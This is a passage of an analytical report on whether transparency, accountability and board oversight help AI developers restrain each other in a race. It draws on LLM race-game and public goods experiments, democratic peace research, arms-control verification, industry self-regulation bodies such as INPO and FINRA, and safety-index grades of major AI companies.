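| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Evolutionary model | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |

Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time in the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5's choices varied most with the risk. It almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was 10 percent and almost never did when it was 90 percent.

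GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its opponent's last move did little to predict the model's next one. For people, the opponent's last move was the best of the five predictors that Pham and colleagues tried, although even all five together predicted people's choices only slightly better than guessing. People also varied more. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns of play. People used all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 game that the researchers examined followed one of two.

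A model can also produce sensible-looking moves without following the game. In a comprehension test, another model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on the wording of the task. Changing the story around the game affected them when the letter P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe, but not when the letters were swapped.

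A researcher could test all three hypotheses by telling a language model that it runs a transparent company with a strong board, but the results would be hard to interpret because models follow such descriptions very closely. Changing a model's assigned attitude from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised its share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played. If a model plays safe after reading that it has a strong board, this may show only that it associates strong boards with safety.

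The choice of model matters just as much in other games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios about dangers such as autonomous weapons, each structured as a simple game. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that was best for both sides 98 percent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 59 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 percent in stag hunts, where cooperation should be easier. Researchers could therefore make the same imaginary companies look careful or reckless by changing the model.

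The races between copies bear on the similarity hypothesis because two copies of a model are about as alike as players can be. The Gemini models mostly raced against their copies, while GPT-5-nano mostly held back, so similarity alone was not enough for restraint. It might still have helped, but testing that would require comparing these races with races between different models.

Role-played simulations provide earlier and weaker evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games from 2020 to 2024 in which people played governments and AI developers. The facilitators recalled that cooperation usually needed government intervention, that deception was common even after agreements, and that companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. These findings are facilitators' impressions,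 and nobody varied the companies' governance, so the games can't test any of the three hypotheses.

### Grouping cooperators together

A more direct question for the joint-governance hypothesis is whether cooperative people cooperate more with each other than with everyone else. Economists have studied this with public goods games, which resemble a prisoner's dilemma with more than two choices. In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, Gächter and Thöni (2005) gave each member of a three-person group 20 units of money to keep or contribute. Each unit contributed paid 0.6 units to every member, so the group received 1.8 units but the contributor got back only 0.6. A selfish player would therefore contribute nothing.

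The researchers had Swiss students play this game once without telling them what would follow. They then put the three highest contributors in a session into one group, the next three into another and so on, and told everyone what their new partners had contributed. These groups played ten more rounds. Other students played ten rounds in random groups. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

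| | Sorted groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Most cooperative third | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| All groups | 13.9 | 9.5 |

Gächter and Thöni ranked the random groups afterwards by how much they had contributed, so 14.1 was the average for the random groups that contributed most. The sorted cooperators still averaged 4.3 units more (*p* = 0.024). This result is what we would expect under joint governance if being well governed makes a company behave like a cooperative person.

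The researchers had predicted that the lowest contributors would give very little when grouped together, but these participants contributed about 8 units on average before cooperation collapsed in the final round. Perhaps they saw that they had nobody to exploit and could earn more only by cooperating. The result gives the similarity hypothesis some support, since people who shared a selfish record cooperated for a while. Two secretive developers might do the same as long as each expects to need the other's restraint later. They would have less reason to continue if one of them were about to gain a decisive lead.

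Penalties changed the results most in random groups. In further sessions, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 units from another member of their group. Average contributions in random groups rose from 9.5 without this option to 16.4 with it. The sorted cooperators hardly used it and contributed about as much as before, while the sorted low contributors used it heavily and still gave only 8.8. Penalties may therefore help a careful developer cooperate with a less careful one, although in this game the other players imposed them, not an outside authority.

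The students in the sorted groups both had similar partners and knew it, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered. *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success* (Junikka, Molleman and colleagues, 2017) separated the two. Its 240 participants played ten rounds in constantly changing groups of four, then 15 rounds in fixed groups. A third of them joined people with similar records and knew it, a third did so without knowing, and the rest joined random groups.

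Sorting had no effect on average contributions, but it widened the gap between the most and least cooperative people (*p* = 0.03). The least cooperative people gave less when grouped together than in random groups, which counts against the similarity hypothesis and differs from what Gächter and Thöni found. Telling people about the sorting had no detectable effect (*p* = 0.42). In the first round after the change, the most cooperative people gave 17.7 out of 20 if they knew about their partners and 15.6 if they didn't. That comparison had only 20 people on each side, and the data are compatible with an effect from about −1.5 to +5.6 units, so knowing could still have a useful effect.

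Other researchers also found that telling people about their partners made little difference. Junikka and colleagues cite a later experiment by Gächter and Thöni in which cooperators did no better when they knew that their partners were like them. In *One bad apple?*, De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) grouped selfish people with conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. The conditional cooperators contributed less as the number of selfish partners rose, whether or not the researchers had told them the make-up of their group.

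That result favours joint governance over own governance, because the same kind of person behaved differently with different partners. It also suggests that cooperators respond mainly to what their partners do. In Junikka and colleagues' experiment, players saw everyone's contributions after each round, so they had little need for labels. Developers see much less of each other's conduct, so they might learn more from knowing a rival's governance. But labels had no clear effect in the first round either, before the new partners had done anything.

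All these experiments sorted people by how cooperative they had already been. A company can publish a great deal and have an active board without being inclined to cooperate, so the results apply to companies only if good governance makes them inclined to cooperate.

### How well players can see each other

Only a few experiments vary transparency itself. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared how people played three versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs but different information. In the first, players saw exactly what their opponent had done. In the second, both players saw the same unreliable signal of past choices. In the third, each player received a separate unreliable signal and couldn't see the other's.

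People sustained cooperation in all three versions. When signals were unreliable, they used more complex strategies and were more forgiving, presumably because a sign of betrayal might be false. Cooperation can therefore survive poor information if players don't retaliate at every suspicious sign. The experiment varied the accuracy of the information but not its delay, so it doesn't test the claim that restraint collapses when breaches take a long time to detect. Forgiveness might also be riskier for a developer, since a single undetected breach could give its rival a lasting lead.

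Some kinds of disclosure can reduce cooperation. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* reports a single-round public goods game in Namibian villages. Some players could see which three people were in their group, while others knew only that their partners were among 11 people in the room. Individual contributions stayed secret in both cases, and people contributed less when they knew who their partners were. Rivals of a developer that publishes its board members and procedures but hides its training runs are in a similar position, because they know who governs it but not whether it is cooperating.

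The monitoring experiment bears on the joint-governance hypothesis because it changes what players can learn about each other's conduct, but both players in a pair always had equally good information. A stronger test would pair a player whose choices are visible with one who can hide them, and compare their restraint with that of pairs where both players' choices are visible and pairs where both can hide them. Some players could also face an outside penalty for choosing Unsafe, to test the effect of accountability. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding transparency, monitoring and liability to their race game, which would suit these pairings.

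## Evidence from states and from other industries

Democracies have virtually never fought a full-scale war against each other, yet they get into wars about as often as other states do. This pattern, which political scientists call the democratic peace, is the closest match in world politics to what the joint-governance hypothesis predicts for AI developers. The overall rate of war counts against the own-governance hypothesis, which would suggest that a democracy's institutions make it peaceful towards everyone. Similarity alone does not explain the pattern either, because dictatorships of the same kind have fought each other. Communist Vietnam fought both communist Cambodia and communist China in the late 1970s.

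### The democratic peace

Maoz and Russett (1993), in *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986*, studied pairs of countries year by year. They kept only neighbours and pairs that included a major power, because most pairs are too far apart and too weak to fight. In 714 of the remaining 36,162 pair-years, one government threatened, displayed or used military force against the other. Democratic pairs made up about 15 percent of the pair-years in one of the main analyses, but only 14 of the disputes were between two democracies, and none of those became a war.

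Joint democracy still predicted fewer disputes after the researchers controlled for wealth, economic growth, alliances, distance and military strength. Without these controls, other differences might explain the result, since most democracies of the period were rich and many were allied with each other. Wealth, growth and alliances each predicted fewer disputes too.

The result depends somewhat on how one measures democracy. In a second list of conflicts, limited to serious crises, joint democracy had a significant effect when the researchers sorted pairs into democratic and other, but not when they used a sliding scale. The scale's formula may partly explain this. Each country had a score between −100 and 100, and a pair's score was the sum of the two divided by one more than their difference. Two countries at 80 therefore scored 160, while a country at 80 and one at 60 scored less than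 7, though both are clearly democracies.

Maoz and Russett tested two explanations for peace between democracies. The first, based on norms, is that politicians who are used to compromise and to losing elections bring the same habits to foreign policy, but can safely do so only with a partner who shares them. Against a dictatorship, they fear that the other side will exploit their moderation, so they act more like the dictatorship. The second, based on institutions, is that a democratic leader has to win over the legislature and the public before going to war, and when both sides are slow to mobilise, diplomats have time to find a settlement. A dictatorship can move faster, which creates an emergency and lets the democratic leader skip the usual steps.

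To separate the two, the researchers compared pairs that had strong norms and weak institutional constraints with pairs that had weak norms and strong constraints. They measured norms in three ways. The table gives the chance of a dispute in any one year.

| How they measured norms | Weak norms, strong constraints | Strong norms, weak constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the political system | 2.89% | 2.11% |
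| Political executions | 5.71% | 2.27% |
| Domestic conflict | 3.96% | 1.97% |

Norms did better on all three measures, though the advantage was less consistent for wars. Among pairs that weren't both democratic, the domestic conflict measure favoured constraints. Constraints seemed to stop disputes from turning into wars without stopping the disputes themselves. Leaders may even threaten more freely when they know the other side can't easily escalate.

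Joint democracy still predicted fewer disputes after the researchers accounted for both norms and constraints. Their measures may be too crude, since the age of a political system is a poor indicator of what its politicians believe. A third explanation is that democratic politics is visible. Opposition parties and journalists argue about foreign policy in public, and voters can punish a leader who breaks a public commitment, so foreign governments have more reason to believe a democracy's promises.

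Survey experiments can vary a country's political system while keeping everything else the same. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would support a military strike on a foreign country. Support was substantially lower when the country was a democracy than when it was an otherwise identical autocracy. People mainly saw the democracy as less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack. They did not expect the strike to be costlier or more likely to fail.

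People may infer more from the word "democracy" than the researchers intended, however. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that Americans who read that a country is a democracy assume it is mostly white. They found this effect mainly among more ethnocentric respondents, who favour their own ethnic group. Similarly, if Anthropic's staff trusted a developer described as well governed, it might be because they assumed it was American.

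Shared interests are another rival explanation. Many democracies shared an enemy during the Cold War, and alliance records capture this only roughly. The choice between explanations matters in practice because, as Gartzke (2000) points out, knowing the cause of peace helps only if people can change that cause or it is already moving in the right direction. If leading American AI companies cooperated because they all feared Chinese competition, a stronger board at one of them would not bring it closer to the others.

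### What carries over to companies

Norms have a fairly direct counterpart in companies. Researchers who move between developers take their ideas about acceptable risk with them. But if norms need time to take hold, as Maoz and Russett assume, AI companies have had little, since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

Institutional constraint applies less well to AI companies. Democratic institutions make it hard to start a war, whereas an AI company builds its next model by default and needs a special decision to stop. A board therefore constrains a company the way a legislature constrains a state only if projects can't go ahead without the board's approval. The people with power over the decision also have different interests, because voters and their families suffer in a war, while a company's shareholders may profit from a race.

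A chief executive can also invoke an emergency by telling the board that a reckless rival is about to release a stronger model, much as a democratic leader can when facing a dictatorship. Checks that work between two careful companies could then fail against a reckless third, as the joint governance explanation predicts.

The evidence on visibility from states applies to companies only if outsiders can see what a company does as well as what it promises. Voters can tell whether their country has gone to war, but a developer's customers can't tell whether it has started a training run it promised to delay. Somebody has to check whether developers keep such promises, and states have found it difficult to let each other make checks of this kind.

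### When proof of compliance exposes a party

Arms control is rare, even though an agreement saves both sides the cost of arming and inspectors can catch cheats. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it is rare because inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps to the agreement if

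[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

*S* is the most that the agreement can offer this state beyond what it would get without one, and the state loses it if the watcher discovers the cheating. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished. If λ is 0.2, *S* is 20, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1, the watcher has to detect at least 19 percent of failed attempts. If the weapon is more valuable and *G* is 60, the minimum rises to 44 percent.

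More openness makes cheating easier to detect but also gives the inspecting state more military information. At some point, that state would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race than to keep the agreement. If that point came at a detection rate of 30 percent, the two states could agree to ban the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one. Coe and Vaynman show that without this side effect, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

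Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But Saddam had reason to fear spying, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons. If an AI developer turned away outside evaluators to protect its trade secrets, its rivals could make the same mistake.

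Between the two world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, and spies could see it in the dockyard. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen.

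The Cold War is a better test of whether governance matters. The United States was much more open than the Soviet Union, and a proposed freeze on nuclear weapons failed in 1964. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missiles from space. Neither country's political system had changed much in between. An open state and a closed one could therefore restrain each other once they could see each other's conduct, which the joint-governance hypothesis does not predict.

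The United States and the Soviet Union later also found a way to inspect without revealing too much. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers that satellites could miss. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The two countries settled on close inspection of a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

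Coe and Vaynman expect more open countries to reach agreements more easily with each other, because each can watch the other without inspectors. This is close to the transparency part of joint governance, but they leave it for others to test. Their case studies show that the problem arose in very different settings, but can't show how often it was the main reason talks failed.

For AI developers, the danger of inspection is that a rival could copy their methods. An evaluator who checks whether a training run has stayed within an agreed limit may also see how the company trains its models, what data it uses and how far ahead it is. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why technology with both military and civilian uses is hard to control. Checking has to be more intrusive when the two uses look alike, and it reveals more when the technology is part of many other activities.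 AI has both problems, since the same data centre can train a dangerous model and serve ordinary customers.

An independent inspector who reported only on compliance would help, but Coe and Vaynman warn that each side must trust the inspector to report violations and to keep everything else secret. Evaluators who later work for a competitor could be a problem for AI companies, much as spies among the inspectors were for Iraq.

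### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

Companies in several other industries have tried to restrain themselves together. American chemical companies did so in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required every member to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members adopted more than 100 management practices covering pollution, safety and relations with their neighbours. But they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

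King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then estimated the emissions expected from each plant given its size and line of business. A plant that emitted more than expected counted as dirty, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

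Companies that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Neither analysis found any benefit from membership.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old rate. Members still made large improvements, so someone looking only at them might have credited the programme. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were, and the statistical models explained only a small part of the changes in pollution.

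King and Lenox suggest that membership in the programme made careless companies look like careful ones, so outsiders found it harder to single out the worst. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, draws on later studies of Responsible Care and names three problems with such programmes: poor performers join to hide their record, members promise an effort they don't make, and companies outside the programme benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

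Such codes may also be more common where companies have more to hide. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Signing a code is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and this caution also applies to the joint pledges that AI companies have made since 2023.

By 2002, the chemical association had tightened its rules, replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King explains that effective programmes rely on pressure from regulators or campaign groups and on impartial checks, often by third parties.

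### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The US nuclear industry set up a stricter system after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended an industry safety body (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010), and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that safety practice had been appalling before the accident and that INPO did a great deal to change it.

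The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experienced staff, some of them from other operators' plants, to inspect and rate each plant. It keeps the ratings from the public, so operators can be frank with inspectors. The industry's chief executives see the ratings at a private meeting, where an executive with a badly run plant has to face the others. INPO achieves restraint with little public transparency because competent people with a stake in the result can see how each plant is run.

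Nuclear operators have a stake in each other's safety because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, which is why Rees calls them hostages of each other. They also have a financial stake, because the Price-Anderson Act makes all reactor operators help pay for damage from a major accident at any one of them. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that operators founded INPO once they realised this, and says that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

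The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also backs INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered it to shut down. The two still work closely together. INPO wrote part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and no similar group of American plants operated without INPO. The operators also had less reason than most companies to cut corners, because there were few of them and, as King and Lenox note, government regulation reduced the competition between them. An electricity company that shut a reactor for repairs didn't have to worry that a rival would use the time to build a better one.

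In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission considered a similar self-governing body for oil companies. One idea, reported in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010), was to give the body's evaluations of drilling projects to insurers and regulators. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that such a body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation. Morse, in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, also regards this as the key point.

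### Brokers who can lose their livelihood

Stockbrokers compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and their self-regulator has stronger formal powers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body created in 2007 from the brokers' association and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. US law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules for them, examines their books and investigates complaints. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar individual brokers from the industry. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion normally puts a firm out of the brokerage business.

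The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises FINRA. It has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

FINRA's best-known failure involved Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a member for years while he ran an enormous fraud through his investment-advice business. FINRA had authority only over the brokerage. An AI inspectorate with authority only over released models might miss a dangerous model that a company used internally but hadn't released.

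### How far AI developers meet the same conditions

Responsible Care, INPO and FINRA differ in what made members take each other's conduct seriously.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one member's failure costs the others | Reputation | Reputation, a share of the damages and perhaps stricter regulation | Some loss of public trust |
| Who inspects | Nobody from outside | INPO staff and people from other plants | FINRA's examiners |
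| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Pressure from other executives, trouble with insurance | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Regulator behind it | None enforcing the codes | NRC | SEC |

Responsible Care shows that a shared reputation isn't enough to make companies change their behavior. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion without changing what the members do. AI developers share a reputation too, and a disaster at one could bring strict regulation on all of them. If the worst fears about AI are right, a disaster could also kill their own staff and customers. But that danger is still hypothetical for many executives, as a reactor accident was before 1979. A smaller accident at one developer might even help the others by sending them customers. Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers also don't have to pay for each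 other's accidents under US law.

Inspection is further along, though still well short of INPO's. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. INPO's inspectors visit every operator, but an AI company can usually refuse to let evaluators in, and the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse. Using inspectors from rival companies would also be riskier in AI than in nuclear power, because an engineer who visited a competitor could bring home a valuable training method.

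Penalties and regulators are weaker still. California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, but no AI industry body can put a developer out of business the way FINRA can with a broker. A 2026 proposal for an AI standards body was modeled on FINRA. Such a body would need a law making membership compulsory, because otherwise the most reckless developers could stay out.

Competition may be the hardest condition to meet. FINRA shows that fierce competitors can follow common rules, but a broker that does so loses only some business for a while, whereas a developer that pauses may fall behind permanently. Nuclear operators hardly faced this problem. AI developers would therefore probably need larger penalties or faster detection of breaches than nuclear operators did.

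We can't learn from INPO and FINRA whether well-governed companies treat each other better than they treat the rest, because practically every company in those industries had to accept the same oversight. Part of their effect fits the own-governance hypothesis, since a broker that cheats faces a fine no matter which rival it was trying to beat. The rules may also reassure each member that the others are bound by them, as joint governance requires. An American AI body would separate the two effects better, because DeepSeek and Alibaba would remain outside it, and we could see whether its members still followed the rules when a Chinese rival was catching up.

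## How AI developers differ in transparency, accountability and oversight

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish more about safety than the other large developers do, and more people and procedures can check their projects. Meta comes next, ahead of SpaceXAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. This ranking is based mainly on published grades, but the companies' legal structures and dealings with outside evaluators are broadly consistent with it.

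### Grades for safety practice

The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, from public documents and a questionnaire that five companies answered, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

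The table shows seven developers' overall results and their grades in the three domains most relevant to governance. The index lists SpaceXAI under its earlier name, xAI.

| | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B− | C+ | C |
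| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B− | C | C− |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | 0.87 | D | D− | D− |
| SpaceXAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | F | F |

Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions its chatbots receive) and a detailed description of how its models should behave. OpenAI published only such a description, SpaceXAI published only some prompts, and the others published neither.

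DeepSeek and Alibaba are more open than these grades suggest in one respect, because outsiders can study their open-weight models directly. DeepSeek also releases copies of its models saved partway through training. But outsiders can learn little from a finished model about how a company decides what is safe or what it is building next. A rival would need to know those things to check whether the company was keeping a promise to slow down.

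The institute's reviewers graded safety frameworks using indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. The indicators cover how a company identifies risks, what level of risk triggers a response, what the response is and who is responsible for it. Reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks, but Alibaba earned a D− for having safety teams and signing general commitments.

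Even the better frameworks rarely quantify the level of danger that would trigger stronger protections, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company has reached it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped the promises to pause in earlier versions of their frameworks.

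The governance grades combine a company's legal structure with its treatment of employees who report dangers. The institute scored each company's reporting policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while SpaceXAI averaged 1.0, Alibaba 0.5 and DeepSeek 0. Anthropic scored 10 for letting staff and investigators exchange messages anonymously, but 0 on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, where OpenAI and Google both scored 10. That gap could matter if an employee thought the chief executive was breaking the company's safety rules.

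Companies with good policies don't always treat people well. Meta's written policy scored fairly well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies.

Letter grades exaggerate some of the changes since December. OpenAI's score is only 0.02 below a C+, and the institute's report gives it a C in one place and a C+ in another. Meta's rise from D to D+ could reflect a change in score almost as small. SpaceXAI's fall was larger, at least 0.35 points if the grade boundaries stayed the same. The fall may partly reflect two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, because reviewers criticised the company over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. SpaceXAI also left the questionnaire unanswered for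 the first time.

A developer's rank can change while its grade stays the same. In December, Fortune (2025) listed SpaceXAI fourth, Meta sixth and Alibaba last of eight. By July, SpaceXAI had fallen to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth. Alibaba had risen to sixth of nine, still with a D−.

### Scores for disclosure

A second index measures only what companies disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including what they reveal about training data, risks and their models' effects on society. The average was 40 out of 100, a significant fall from the previous edition, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The fall may overstate how much more secretive companies have become, because the researchers also replaced some indicators and set a higher bar for others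 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

SpaceXAI scored 14, among the lowest results since the index began in 2023. It disclosed nothing about the data behind its model, the model's risks or its efforts to reduce them. Stanford HAI's companion article, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, not on industry-wide pressures. That helps test the joint-governance hypothesis, because companies in the same country and market can then differ in how open they are.

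The two indexes measure somewhat different things. Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own disclosure reports for the Stanford researchers, who had to write the reports for Anthropic, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves. Anthropic still came first for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's index, which considers policy positions and public warnings about risk as well as technical details. The Stanford scores are also ageing. They cover models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

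### Who can overrule management

An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special share that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The company's seven co-founders hold another special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot outvote the trust on its four seats or the co-founders on general matters. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes this voting structure from the company's filings.

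Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei can't control it alone. The trust also can't dismiss him directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can elect and remove directors. To remove a chief executive, it would have to find directors willing to do so.

The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust serves good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The newest is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

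The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The board's nominating committee is less independent. Stock-exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having only independent directors on that committee because the trust controls most board seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used the exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister.

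At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation controls the for-profit business. OpenAI planned to end this control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company. Within the business, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of new models, but the Future of Life Institute notes that management can override the group.

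OpenAI's board has already found that such power can be hard to use. In November 2023, it fired chief executive Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable equity, and that two of the directors who had voted to fire him resigned. Anthropic's trust could face similar pressure. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicts that the share sale will make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, and they could lose a lot of money if the trust stopped a major product.

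Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. Google is an ordinary for-profit company, and its management can overrule DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which internal group, if any, could stop a release that executives wanted, and it found no mechanism for auditing the company's safety framework.

Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of its shareholder votes, and its safety framework gives the board no power over decisions to release models. Outsiders have more influence through the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta resisted activist shareholders for years over policy issues including children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the child-safety concerns. Such a payment is a form of accountability, but it came long after the first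 complaints and would be little help against an irreversible AI disaster.

A month after its founding in 2023, SpaceXAI accepted a legal constraint by becoming a benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated duty to society as well as shareholders. It quietly gave up that status in May 2024 but continued to claim it in court for about another year. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026 and then sold shares to the public in an offering that concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no advisory, audit or oversight body in SpaceXAI's safety framework, and no clear statement of who decides what to do when a model crosses a danger threshold.

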